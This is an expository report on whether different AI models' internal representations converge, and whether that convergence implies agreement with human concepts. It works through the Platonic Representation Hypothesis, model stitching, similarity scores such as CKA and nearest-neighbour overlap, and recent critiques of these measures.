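# Whether convergence among AI representations implies convergence with human concepts

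## The question, and the argument behind it

An artificial neural network turns each input, such as a word, a photograph or a sound clip, into a list of numbers that it uses in its later computations. Researchers who compare these lists across networks claim that separate models, built by different teams and fed different data, increasingly organise the same inputs in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known version of this claim, that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. People also learned their categories from the world, so one might infer that machines that converge on the world's structure should end up with much the same categories. But models could also agree with one another on categories that people would not recognise, because they are much finer than ours, divide things differently,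 or are impossible for a person to learn.

The question matters in practice because people instruct AI systems in human words. An instruction such as "do not harm animals" works as intended only if the system's internal category covers roughly what people mean by "animal". Anyone who inspects a model's internals depends on the same match. If they label a pattern of numbers "deception", the label is misleading if the pattern covers different cases from those people call deception.

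### Representations and similarity structure

A representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes for an input. The word can also mean the function that assigns these vectors. You can picture each vector as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) give the standard example in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, where the arrow for "cat" points in a similar direction to the arrow for "kitten" and a very different direction from the arrow for "truck".

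A toy model with four numbers per item shows how the comparison works (real models use hundreds or thousands). It assigns cat the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), kitten (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), sparrow (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and truck (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying two items' vectors entry by entry and adding the results gives their similarity. For cat and kitten, that is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. Because every vector here has length 1, the similarity is also the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarities of all the pairs form a table.

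| | cat | kitten | sparrow | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0 |
| kitten | 0.96 | 1 | 0.48 | 0 |
| sparrow | 0.64 | 0.48 | 1 | 0 |
| truck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This table is the model's similarity structure, technically called a kernel. It shows which inputs the model places close together and which far apart.

Researchers compare tables because the raw vectors of two models are not comparable. Ramidi and Scharp explain that even two runs of one training algorithm on the same data set produce different vectors, because each run starts from random values, but the relations between the vectors stay the same. If a second toy model listed the same four numbers in reverse order, cat would become (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). None of its vectors would equal the first model's vector for the same item, but its table would be identical. Huh and colleagues therefore define the alignment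 of two representations as the similarity of their two kernels. A simple score correlates the entries of one table with the matching entries of the other, leaving out the diagonal, which gives six distinct entries for four items and almost half a million for a thousand.

People can also produce a table of the same shape by rating how alike each pair of items is, and a researcher can correlate their table with a model's. But these tables record only degrees of similarity, without the names and boundaries that most people would expect a concept to have.

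### Human concepts, grain and carving

Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main candidates: a mental representation, an ability (for instance to tell cats from other things and draw inferences about them), and an abstract object, roughly the meaning of a word. Cognitive scientists mostly take the first view. Within that view, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes the concept, which refers to things in the world, from the information a person uses to recognise those things and reason about them.

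Comparing people and machines doesn't require settling all this. For that purpose, a human concept is a category or dimension that people use to sort, name and reason about things. Researchers study it through the names people give things, the items they judge to be alike, and the items they judge to be good or poor examples.

The most obvious part of a concept is its membership. The concept of a bird, for example, includes sparrows but not trucks. An old tradition held that a definition determines membership, as "unmarried man" is supposed to determine who is a bachelor. In *Family Resemblances*, the psychologists Rosch and Mervis (1975) argued that members of many everyday categories are instead linked by overlapping similarities. They illustrated this with four items that have the features AB, BC, CD and DE. Each item shares a feature with a neighbour, but no feature is common to all four.

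Some members of a category are more typical than others. A chair, for example, is a more typical piece of furniture than a radio. Similarly, it sounds natural to say that a penguin is "technically a bird", but wrong to say that of a robin. A model could therefore sort birds from non-birds perfectly and still differ from people, if it treated penguins as being just as typical as robins.

Concepts also come in levels. A sparrow is also a bird and an animal. In everyday naming, people favour a middle level, which psychologists call the basic level. In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), Rosch describes category systems as having a vertical dimension, along which collie, dog, mammal and animal differ, and a horizontal one, along which dog, cat, car and bus differ. This report uses two terms throughout that correspond roughly to these dimensions.

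Grain is how finely a system divides a domain. Someone who knows only "bird" and an expert who tells sparrows from finches and wrens differ in grain. The difference is harmless in one respect, because merging the expert's smaller categories recovers "bird".

Carving is where a system draws its boundaries, at whatever grain. Take an apple, a tomato and a carrot. A cook puts the tomato with the carrot, as vegetables, and a botanist puts it with the apple, as a fruit. Both have sorted three things into two groups, so neither is finer than the other, and no merging of the cook's groups will produce the botanist's. (Ordinary speakers seem to want it both ways. The lists of examples that Rosch and Mervis used include the tomato among the vegetables and also, near the bottom, among the fruit.)

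People also differ in how they divide the world into concepts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the distinction between cutting and breaking, which seems obvious to English speakers, is not universal across cultures. So "human concepts" here means the concepts that a given group of people shares, and in some domains there may be few of them.

### The inference in four premises

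The route from agreement among models to agreement with people runs through four claims.

1. Capable models converge: as models become larger and better, their similarity structures come to agree.
2. The structure of the world, rather than training that the models have in common, fixes where they converge.
3. That endpoint includes human concepts, at the grain and with the carving that people give them.
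4. The match survives as the models' capability passes the human level.

If all four premises hold, the most capable systems will have people's concepts among their own and will keep them. Discussions of convergence usually focus on the first two. Ramidi and Scharp, for example, separate five theses that they think the Platonic Representation Hypothesis conflates: that models share a structure, that the shared part is growing, that it represents the world accurately, that this accuracy is rising, and that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. Someone could accept all five and still doubt premise 3, because an accurate representation of the world may divide it into much finer categories than people use, or into different ones.

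Premise 2 matters because how far the agreement can be trusted to extend depends on what causes it. The explanation that supports the argument is that the world itself favours certain summaries, an idea also known as natural abstraction. Ramidi and Scharp list explanations that give it less support. Standard training methods may press all data into one kind of geometry. Cameras and microphones record what human senses pick up, and all the data come from human life on one planet. If these explanations are right, the conclusion about human concepts may still hold for a while, because models that learn from what people write and photograph could pick up people's categories from that material, whatever the world favours. Huh and colleagues also concede that developers often want systems that mimic human reasoning, and that this could pull models towards human-like representations even if other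 kinds of intelligence are possible. A match produced in these ways might not last if the data or the developers' aims changed.

The case for premise 3 is that brains and machines face the same fundamental problem. According to Huh and colleagues, both must efficiently extract the structure underlying images, text and sound. Psychology offers some support. Rosch observes that no culture classifies animals the way Borges's imaginary Chinese encyclopedia does, with categories such as those that belong to the Emperor, stray dogs, and those that have just broken a flower vase. She explains this with two principles. People want as much information as possible for as little mental effort as possible, and the attributes they perceive come in bundles, so that wings go with feathers more often than with fur. Categories that follow these bundles give the most information for the effort. A machine under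 similar pressure, facing the same bundles, might well form the same categories.

Yet both of Rosch's principles depend on who is doing the categorising. She writes of the *perceived* world. A dog perceives smells that people cannot, and an object counts as something to sit on only for a creature that sits. Economy also varies, because it involves ignoring differences that are irrelevant to the categoriser's purposes. A system with far more memory than a person, and other purposes, has less reason to ignore the differences that people ignore. I expect this to affect grain more than carving, but it could affect both.

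Premise 4 extends the claim to future systems. A close match today is evidence about systems of today's ability, but human concepts reflect human senses, memory and needs, which a more capable system need not share. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that there may be concepts humans can never acquire because of their intellectual limits. A system that had such concepts might also keep the human ones, or it might stop using them.

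### Possible outcomes

Four outcomes are worth keeping apart, and the category "bird" can stand for the rest.

- **Match.** The model has a category that covers what people call birds, with robins near the centre and penguins at the edge.
- **Finer division that still contains the human concept.** The model has hundreds of narrow categories, some of them perhaps without a name in any language, and together a set of them makes up exactly the birds. A person could recover "bird" by merging them, provided someone knew which ones to merge.
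- **Different boundaries.** The model groups sparrows with bats and moths, and penguins with seals. If these are its smallest categories, no merging yields "bird".
- **A match that peaks and then declines.** The model's categories approach people's as it improves, and move away again once it passes them.

A decline could lead to either kind of mismatch, and one could be considerably more harmful than the other. The outcome could also vary by subject. A system might share people's concepts of animals, divide diseases more finely than any doctor does, and draw the boundaries of "fair" or "harmful" differently from people.

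### Why agreement between models leaves the question open

Suppose we have three similarity tables for the same items, one from model A, one from model B, and one from a group of people. A's table correlates at 0.9 with B's and at 0.5 with the people's. How well does B's table agree with the people's?

Correlation is not always transitive. Safer and Watson (2008) point out in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* that X can correlate positively with Y, and Y with Z, even when X does not correlate positively with Z. A statistics post, *Correlation is Not (Always) Transitive*, gives an everyday example. Its author drinks more beer and reads more books on holiday, but does not drink more beer when reading more books.

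Geometry gives the exact limits. One can treat a correlation as the cosine of an angle, so that 0.9 corresponds to about 26 degrees and 0.5 to 60 degrees. Angles of this kind obey the triangle inequality, as Cook (2019), in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive*, explains: the angle between two directions is never larger than the sum of their angles to a third. B therefore stands at least 34 and at most 86 degrees from the people. In terms of correlations, with *a* for the correlation between the models and *b* for the one between A and people, B's correlation with people lies within

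*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) = 0.45 ± √(0.19 × 0.75),

which runs from about 0.07 to about 0.83. B might agree with people far better than A does, or hardly at all.

The midpoint, 0.45, is a reasonable guess for someone who knows nothing else. The LessWrong forum discussion *when is correlation transitive* adds that knowing what drives the correlations can improve on that guess. This gives premise 2 a further use, because the reason A and B agree bears on whether B shares the part of A's structure that people share.

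Now let the models converge, while A's correlation with people stays at 0.5.

| Correlation between A and B | Possible correlation between B and people |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.27 to 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 to 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 to 0.62 |
| 0.999 | 0.46 to 0.54 |

The range narrows to 0.5. Two nearly identical models must be at nearly the same distance from people, but their similarity doesn't determine what that distance is. If A's distance had been 0.1, B's would have approached 0.1, and the two models would have converged just as well.

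The reverse inference, that models close to people are also fairly close to one another, is much safer. If A and B each correlate with people at 0.95, then by the same formula they correlate with each other at 0.8 or higher. But similarity among models doesn't establish how close they are to people, so that has to be measured directly.

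## The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its argument

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis combines the first two premises, that capable models converge and that the structure of the world explains why. Huh and colleagues argue that neural networks with different training objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". They published this as a position paper, a format for defending a view, and conjecture that larger models and more varied data and tasks drive the convergence.

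In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis," a statistical model of reality represents how probable events in the world are, separately and together. No network has access to the events themselves. A camera turns a thunderstorm into pixels, a witness turns it into a sentence, and a network may receive only one of the two. Both records come from the same storm, so a network that models either of them well enough should pick up the statistics of storms. The training data are like the shadows in Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things.

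### Stitching and universality

The idea that networks learn interchangeable representations is about ten years older than the hypothesis. A deep network processes an image in layers, each transforming the previous layer's output. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a simple trainable layer that translates between them. Researchers now call this method model stitching. If the hybrid classifies images about as well as the intact network, the lower layers must supply the information the upper layers need, in a form that a simple translation can make usable.

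The upper layers came from AlexNet, an image classifier whose top prediction is wrong 43% of the time. Without the translating layer, the hybrids were wrong more than 99% of the time. With it, the error depended on where the networks were joined and on the donor network's training data.

| Join after layer | Error, donor trained on the same object photographs | Error, donor trained on photographs of places |
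|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% |

The early layers are almost fully interchangeable, while the later ones depend more on the task. Early layers mostly detect edges and textures, and categories such as "dog" or "kitchen" emerge in later layers. The networks therefore agreed least in the layers most relevant to human concepts, although even the worst hybrid did far better than chance.

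Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used model stitching to test two extreme scenarios for training. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every network develops its own incompatible internal representations. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks develop roughly the same ones, like the happy families in the first line of Tolstoy's novel. Most of their results favoured the Anna Karenina scenario. The lower layers of a network trained without labels could replace those of a network trained with labels, reducing accuracy by at most about five percentage points. Layers trained on 25,000 images even improved a network trained on 10,000.

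The success of the networks trained without labels suggests that human labels don't cause vision models to learn similar representations, though people still took the photographs. Bansal and colleagues also trained networks only to tell animals from objects, using a ten-category data set. The first half of these networks' layers worked as well in a network trained on all ten categories as that network's own first half, so they had learned finer distinctions than their two labels required. But training details affected the later layers, and the study tested only vision models, mostly in pairs with the same architecture.

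A successful stitch can also be weak evidence that two representations are similar. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that a stitch between small networks can reach high accuracy even when it joins layers that are far apart, provided that the sending layer is deeper than the receiving one. They suspect that the stitch gives the upper layers something different from their normal input that still leads to similar answers. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) likewise describes stitches trained only to match the final output as potentially too forgiving. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) formally links stitching to the similarity tables of the previous section by showing that kernel alignment bounds the error after stitching. Similar tables therefore make for good stitched networks, but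 a stitched network can also perform well without them.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked instead at individual features, which are neurons or combinations of neurons that respond to something identifiable. Their universality claim is that analogous features, and analogous connections between them, form across models and tasks. They had found curve detectors in four well-known vision networks, as well as "high-low frequency detectors", which respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. They called this evidence anecdotal, and it covered only a couple of low-level features.

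The researchers had not expected to find high-low frequency detectors. The feature has no everyday name, but it makes sense once someone explains that it seems to help find the edge of an object against a blurred background. So models can share a feature that people have no word for but can still understand. Olah and colleagues also raise a problem for anyone who compares networks by correlation. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies could correlate highly because both respond to most photographs of dogs, even though only the fur detector would respond to a fur coat.

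### The two experiments

Huh and colleagues compared similarity structures directly, using a mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each photograph, the score compares the ten others that each of two models places closest to it. If the two sets share three photographs, the score for that photograph is 0.3. The score for the two models is the average over all photographs, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

Huh and colleagues tested 78 vision models on 19 standard image-classification tasks. They counted a task as solved if a simple classifier trained on the model's vectors reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. They then grouped the models by the number of tasks solved and measured the agreement within each group on 1,000 photographs from the Places-365 data set. The models that solved the most tasks agreed closely with one another, while those that solved few varied more.

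Seventeen of the models in the sample were vision transformers, including some very large ones. Another 60 were smaller networks of an older design, many trained on synthetic images, that learned by contrasting pairs of images. The transformers probably dominate the strongest group, so part of the agreement within it could come from their shared architecture. Competence was also measured on tasks that people had chosen.

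The other experiment compared vision models with language models. Because the two take different inputs, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. Each vision model's table held the similarities between the images, and each language model's table held the similarities between the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its table agreed with those of the vision models, and better vision models also agreed more with language models. The trend was roughly linear. CLIP models, which learn from images and text together, agreed with language models more than the others did, but that agreement fell after further training on image classification alone.

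The highest score was about 0.16, meaning that the best pair of models shared an average of 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Two random lists of ten would share only about 0.1 neighbours on average, so the models agreed far more than unrelated ones would. This comparison slightly overstates their agreement, because Huh and colleagues tried many pairs of layers and kept the best match. More than eight of the ten neighbours still differed, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

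The choice of score matters too. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* first used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two whole similarity tables, and found only a very weak trend. It defends the switch to comparing neighbours by arguing that models need not agree on exactly how unlike an orange and Bill Gates are. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later found that agreement on neighbours remains after a correction for model size, but most of the agreement on whole tables does not. The score also describes only the inputs tested, because two representations can have the same structure on one set of inputs and differ on others, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out.

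Huh and colleagues also found that language models whose similarity tables were closer to those of DINOv2, a vision model, did better at common-sense reasoning and mathematics problems. They take this as evidence that the models are approaching an accurate picture of reality. The evidence is weak because larger language models tend to improve at everything, and their agreement with vision models could also simply increase with size.

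### Three pressures towards convergence

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures to explain why models would converge, and support them with earlier research and diagrams. Neither of their experiments separates the effects of these pressures. All three might produce agreement among models, but some give more reason than others to expect the models to share human concepts.

Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, so a model that must perform more tasks has fewer options. For example, a model that only has to tell birds from mammals can sort a robin, an owl, a squirrel and a bat into two groups. If it must also tell which animals are active at night, it needs four groups, one for each animal. Ten unrelated yes-or-no tasks could require up to 1,024 groups. Adding tasks therefore favours finer division. The human category "bird" survives as long as some task depends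 on it, because merging the robin's group with the owl's recovers it.

Now suppose that no task depends on distinguishing birds from other animals, and the model only has to tell which animals are active at night and which can fly. The owl and the bat then share a group, so no combination of groups matches "bird". All models trained on these tasks could agree on the three groups that remain. Having many tasks makes models agree with one another, but whether they also agree with people depends on which tasks are chosen. In practice people choose most of the tasks. A language model, for example, has to predict where people will write the word "bird", and retaining the distinction helps it do so.

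Larger capacity is one reason to expect AI representations to converge. If there is a best representation for the usual training objectives, a larger model is more likely to contain a close approximation to it. Large models should therefore end up with similar representations, while small ones end up with different compromises. This argument doesn't show that the best representation is the human one. If capacity bears on human concepts at all, it counts slightly against models matching people in how finely they divide things into categories, because Rosch explained people's categories partly by the need to save mental effort, and a larger system has less need to economize.

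Two models can give the same answers through different internal computations, and a model with a billion parameters could use a very convoluted one. But Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks favour simple fits to the data, and that larger networks do so more strongly. Some of this preference comes from penalties that developers add to training, and some from the way networks learn even without them.

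The pressure toward simplicity offers the most hope of a match with human concepts that doesn't depend on people's choice of tasks. A simple account of the living world would use the correlation between wings and feathers, and people's categories use it too. But what counts as simple depends on the learner. A distinction that a network can draw with a small change to its weights may be hard for a person to remember or put into words, and the reverse may also be true. Huh and colleagues also suggest that the endpoint of convergence could be simple because the fundamental laws of nature are. That analogy doesn't help much with human concepts, since the laws of physics can be stated without concepts like "bird".

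### The formal argument

Huh and colleagues support the hypothesis with a proof for an idealised world, which they offer as one possible account of what the shared representation could be. This world is a sequence of separate events that follow an unknown probability distribution. Three of these events might be seeing a nest, seeing a robin and seeing a bat.

An observation function turns each event into a record, such as a patch of pixels or a word. The proof requires this function to be one-to-one (a bijection), so the same event always gives the same record and no two events give the same record.

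Next comes the co-occurrence probability, which measures how often two records fall close together in time. Suppose that nests and robins each make up 0.1 of all records, and that the pair "nest, robin" makes up 0.04 of all pairs of nearby records. If the two were unrelated, the pair would make up only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The logarithm of the ratio between these figures is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

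PMI(nest, robin) = ln(0.04 / (0.1 × 0.1)) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

A PMI of zero means that two things occur together as often as they would by chance. A positive value means more often, and a negative value less often.

The learner in the proof is a contrastive one, a common type that trains on pairs. Some pairs are positive, meaning that the two records really occurred close together. The rest are negative, with each record drawn independently. The learner has to tell which kind it has in front of it. It does so by assigning a vector to each record and using the dot product of two vectors (the entry-by-entry multiplication of the previous section) as its estimate of the log odds that the pair is positive. If *p* is the share of positive pairs in training, the best possible estimate for records *a* and *b* is

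*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = ln[*p* P(*a*, *b*) / ((1 − *p*) P(*a*) P(*b*))] = PMI(*a*, *b*) + ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)].

If there are equal numbers of positive and negative pairs, the last term is zero. A nest and robin pair is then four times as likely to be positive as negative, and the ideal dot product is 1.39. If one pair in five is positive, the odds fall to even and the ideal dot product is 0. The shift is the same for every pair, so it doesn't change which pairs are more similar than others.

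Vectors with exactly these dot products don't always exist. Huh and colleagues prove that they do under a smoothness condition, which holds in worlds where different events never occur together more often than chance and each event strongly tends to recur near itself. They acknowledge that the condition is somewhat strict. It isn't necessary, however, so exact vectors may exist for the nest and the robin even though that pair violates it.

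Now let a second network learn from words instead of pixels. Because both observation functions are one-to-one, the word "nest" turns up exactly when a nest comes into view. All the probabilities are therefore the same in the text as in the images, and so are all the PMI values. Writing *X* for the images, *Y* for the text and *c* for each network's constant,

*f*ₓ(*a*) · *f*ₓ(*b*) − *c*ₓ = PMI(*a*, *b*) = *f*ᵧ(*a*) · *f*ᵧ(*b*) − *c*ᵧ.

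The two networks have the same kernel, apart from the constants. The same reasoning applies to any other one-to-one modality, including senses that people don't have.

The proof is sound within its scope, but the quantity the networks agree on measures which things tend to occur near each other. A robin and a nest score high, while a robin and an ostrich score low because they rarely appear together, although people call both of them birds. *Reality and Practice* makes the related objection that the mathematics yields only relations between records and doesn't require the Platonic reading. There is also no consensus on what object the representations are converging to, according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026).

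### When observation loses information

Suppose the text comes from a language that uses one word, "flier", for both robins and bats. Bats, like robins, make up 0.1 of all events, and they occur near nests only as often as chance predicts, with a joint probability of 0.01. The word "flier" then makes up 0.2 of the records and occurs near "nest" with probability 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. Its PMI with "nest" is ln(0.05 / (0.1 × 0.2)) = ln 2.5, or about 0.92.

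| Pair of events | PMI in the images | PMI in the text |
|---|---|---|
| nest and robin | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| nest and bat | 0 | 0.92 |

The network that learns from images associates nests with robins but not with bats. The network that learns from text cannot distinguish robins from bats, so it gives both the same value for nests, which is wrong for each. More training doesn't help, because its data doesn't contain the difference.

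This failure matters for the inference to human concepts because ordinary category words all work like "flier". "Bird" covers robins, owls and ostriches, and grouping different things is much of what a concept does. The proof therefore applies exactly only to a language in which every event has its own expression. If models do approach the kernel of the underlying events, they approach something finer than the categories that single words express, and the proof doesn't show how to recover those categories from it.

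Real texts recover part of the loss by combining words. "A robin on the edge of a nest" picks out far fewer scenes than "bird" does. To test whether such detail matters, Huh and colleagues took photographs with very long captions, had a language model shorten the captions to various lengths, and found that longer captions agreed better with the images. This fits the formal argument, and it also means that vision and language agreed more as the text moved away from bare category names.

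*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* suggests a weaker version of the hypothesis for observations that lose information. The poorer representation would align with the richer one only up to a limit, set by how much information the two inputs share and by each model's capacity. The paper leaves open whether this limit matters in practice. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) has since re-examined the assumption that each image pairs with exactly one text.

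### The colour study

Huh and colleagues tested the argument on real colour data. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most four pixels apart, from small photographs and calculated the PMI of every pair of colours. For language, they put 20 colour words into short sentences and took the resulting vectors from two models trained only on text. They then arranged the colours in three dimensions so that the distances fitted each set of similarities as closely as possible. They compared these arrangements with CIELAB, a standard colour space in which equal distances are meant to look like equal differences to people.

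After rotation, scaling and, where necessary, mirroring, the arrangements from images and from text both roughly resembled the human one. The language half of the study builds on Abdou and colleagues' *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), which found that distances between colour terms in language models reflect human perception, and more closely in larger models. The resemblance is striking because the language models had never been shown a colour, and the image arrangement came from pixel counts, without a neural network.

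Colour is a favourable case, however. Three dimensions are enough to describe it. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface, so colours that occur together also tend to look alike, whereas robins and nests occur together but look different. Cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes respond to roughly those ranges of light, so the photographs already represented colour much as human vision does. The test used only 20 words, which came from human speakers. Even for colour, Abdou and colleagues thought a complete match unlikely, because much besides perception shapes how people use language.

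The study also compares only layouts, which don't mark the boundary between blue and green. Two systems could share a layout and still put that boundary in different places, so the result doesn't show whether models and people divide colors the same way. For concepts like "fair" or "harmful", there is no agreed equivalent of CIELAB to compare a model with.

### Limits that Huh and colleagues accept

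Some information exists in only one modality. Huh and colleagues doubt that words can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and they ask how an image could express a belief in the freedom of speech. Models that receive fundamentally different information cannot converge on the same representation. The second example is more troubling for human concepts, because many of the concepts that matter most for instructing AI systems are similarly abstract. Agreement between vision and language models can provide little evidence about these concepts, and models must learn about them mostly from what people write.

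"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also restricts its argument to systems that have to do well at many tasks. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and each may work best with shortcuts that don't reflect reality in general. Such shortcuts could become more attractive if energy and computing power run short. Some fields have also converged less than others. When the paper was published, robotics still had no standard way to represent the state of the world, partly because expensive and slow hardware limits the amount of training data.

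Finally, researchers tend to build human-like AI. Huh and colleagues add that designs that happen to suit the available computer chips are more likely to succeed, which narrows the range of models further. Both tendencies would make existing systems resemble one another whatever the world is like, but only the preference for human-like AI would also bring them closer to people.

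## How much models agree, and at what grain

The highest agreement score for any pair of vision and language models that Huh and colleagues tested was about 0.16. In 2026, several groups re-examined this result, often with the same models and the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions. They reached different conclusions, mostly because they measured different kinds of agreement.

### Two ways to score agreement

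As a formula, the mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average, over all items *i*, of

|*N*ₐ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᵦ(*i*)| / *k*,

where *N*ₐ(*i*) and *N*ᵦ(*i*) are the *k* items that models A and B place closest to *i*, and the top line counts those that appear in both sets. With *k* = 10 and 1,024 items, two unrelated models score 10/1,023 on average, or about 0.01, so 0.16 is 16 times the chance level.

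Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses every entry in the two similarity tables. It first centres each table: from every entry, it subtracts the mean of that entry's row and the mean of its column, and adds back the mean of the whole table. If *A* and *B* are the centred tables, then

CKA = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ*B*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *A*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *B*ᵢⱼ²).

This is the same cosine, computed between whole tables instead of single vectors. It equals 1 if the centred tables are identical apart from scale.

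The toy model with a cat, a kitten, a sparrow and a truck shows how the scores can differ. Its similarities were 0.96 for cat and kitten, 0.64 for cat and sparrow, 0.48 for kitten and sparrow, and 0 for the truck with anything. Suppose a second model gives 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 for the same pairs. The two models agree perfectly on each animal's nearest neighbour, but their CKA is only about 0.91 because the second model spreads the animals much further apart.

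### How chance inflates the scores

Gröger and colleagues identified two reasons why larger models can look more alike even if they have nothing in common.

One is width, the number of entries in a model's vectors. Long random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so a very wide model that had learned nothing would produce a table with ones on the diagonal and values near zero everywhere else. Any two such tables match well. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the chance level of CKA that depends on each model's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its vectors vary substantially. If two unrelated models both have an effective dimension of 500, their expected CKA on 1,024 items is 500/1,023, or about 0.49. The chance level of the neighbour score stays at 0.01 regardless of width.

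The other reason is depth. Researchers rarely know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare all of them and report the best match. Two models with 24 layers each give 576 comparisons, and two with 48 layers give 2,304. Even if the scores vary only by chance, the highest of 2,304 will tend to be higher than the highest of 576.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, and recompute the score many times, including the search for the best layers. The shuffled scores show what chance alone can produce. The threshold is the value that only about 5% of them exceed, and the corrected score is

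(raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the raw score is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how closely each similarity score tracked the language model's capability. The correction lowered CKA's correlation with capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. These correlations don't measure how much the models agree. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after correction. The researchers conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. They present this as a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis and name it after Aristotle.

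### Whether the correction removes real agreement

Shi and colleagues accept that raw CKA is inflated, but argue that the correction can erase or reverse a trend. The pair of layers with the highest chance level tends to set the correction's threshold, but the best match may come from other layers. For example, if a small model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one has 0.60 and 0.45, their corrected scores are 0.38 and 0.27. The larger model then appears less aligned than the small one.

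They then scored how consistently CKA rose with model size in four families of language models, from 1 if it rose at every step to −1 if it fell at every step.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The correction removed or reversed the trend in the three families where the chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, from the middle or the end of each model, the trend kept the same direction in all four families.

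This reopens the question of whether whole similarity tables converge but doesn't settle it. Two of the families contain only three sizes of model, too few for a reliable trend. The result also depends on how researchers prepare the vectors. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before scaling each vector to length 1. When Shi and colleagues skipped the clipping, the trend at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA, and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbour score. So even the neighbour trend, which passes the shuffling test, can depend on a technical choice unrelated to the world or to concepts.

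Agreement measured by CKA can also be high even when it shows no trend. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues gave language models much richer descriptions of the same 1,024 images. CKA between vision and language models then rose from 0.66 to 0.82, even after the correction.

### Relations and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to comparing the neighbour score with CKA because they differ in two ways. The neighbour score is local and doesn't use exact distances, while CKA is global and does. If one trend survives and the other doesn't, either difference could be the cause.

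They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. It uses a minimum spanning tree, which links all the items into one network with the smallest possible total distance and no loops. For 1,024 items, the tree has 1,023 links, and the measure is the share of links two models have in common. All 204 pairs shared more links than expected by chance, and the share generally grew with capability. You et al. infer that agreement on relations extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

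Shi and colleagues point out that such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models they studied, about 88% of the shared links were of this kind, so comparing trees mostly repeats the neighbour score with *k* = 1. The remaining links, which connect separate clusters, also overlapped more than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but they could not establish that this overlap grows with model size.

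You and colleagues also made both measures gradually stricter about distance, so that each shared neighbour or link counts for less the more the two models disagree about its length. The table shows how much a 10% disagreement reduces a link's weight at each level of strictness, and how much of the original agreement remained on average.

| Strictness | Weight of a link with a 10% disagreement | Neighbour agreement remaining | Tree agreement remaining |
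|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant | 0.91 | 86% | 83% |
| Intermediate | 0.39 | 39% | 35% |
| Strict | 0.0001 | 6% | 5% |

The decline is expected, since a stricter test always lowers the scores. But at both scales, agreement also rose less with capability as the test became stricter, which is more informative. This supports Gröger and colleagues' claim about distances and suggests that it holds beyond close neighbours.

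Vision and language models disagree about which of two pairs of items is more alike, not just about the scale on which they measure similarity. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting conversions from one model's distances to the other's. Allowing any conversion that preserves the order of the pairs explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight line did, so a difference in scale can't account for the mismatch.

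### Ten neighbours among millions

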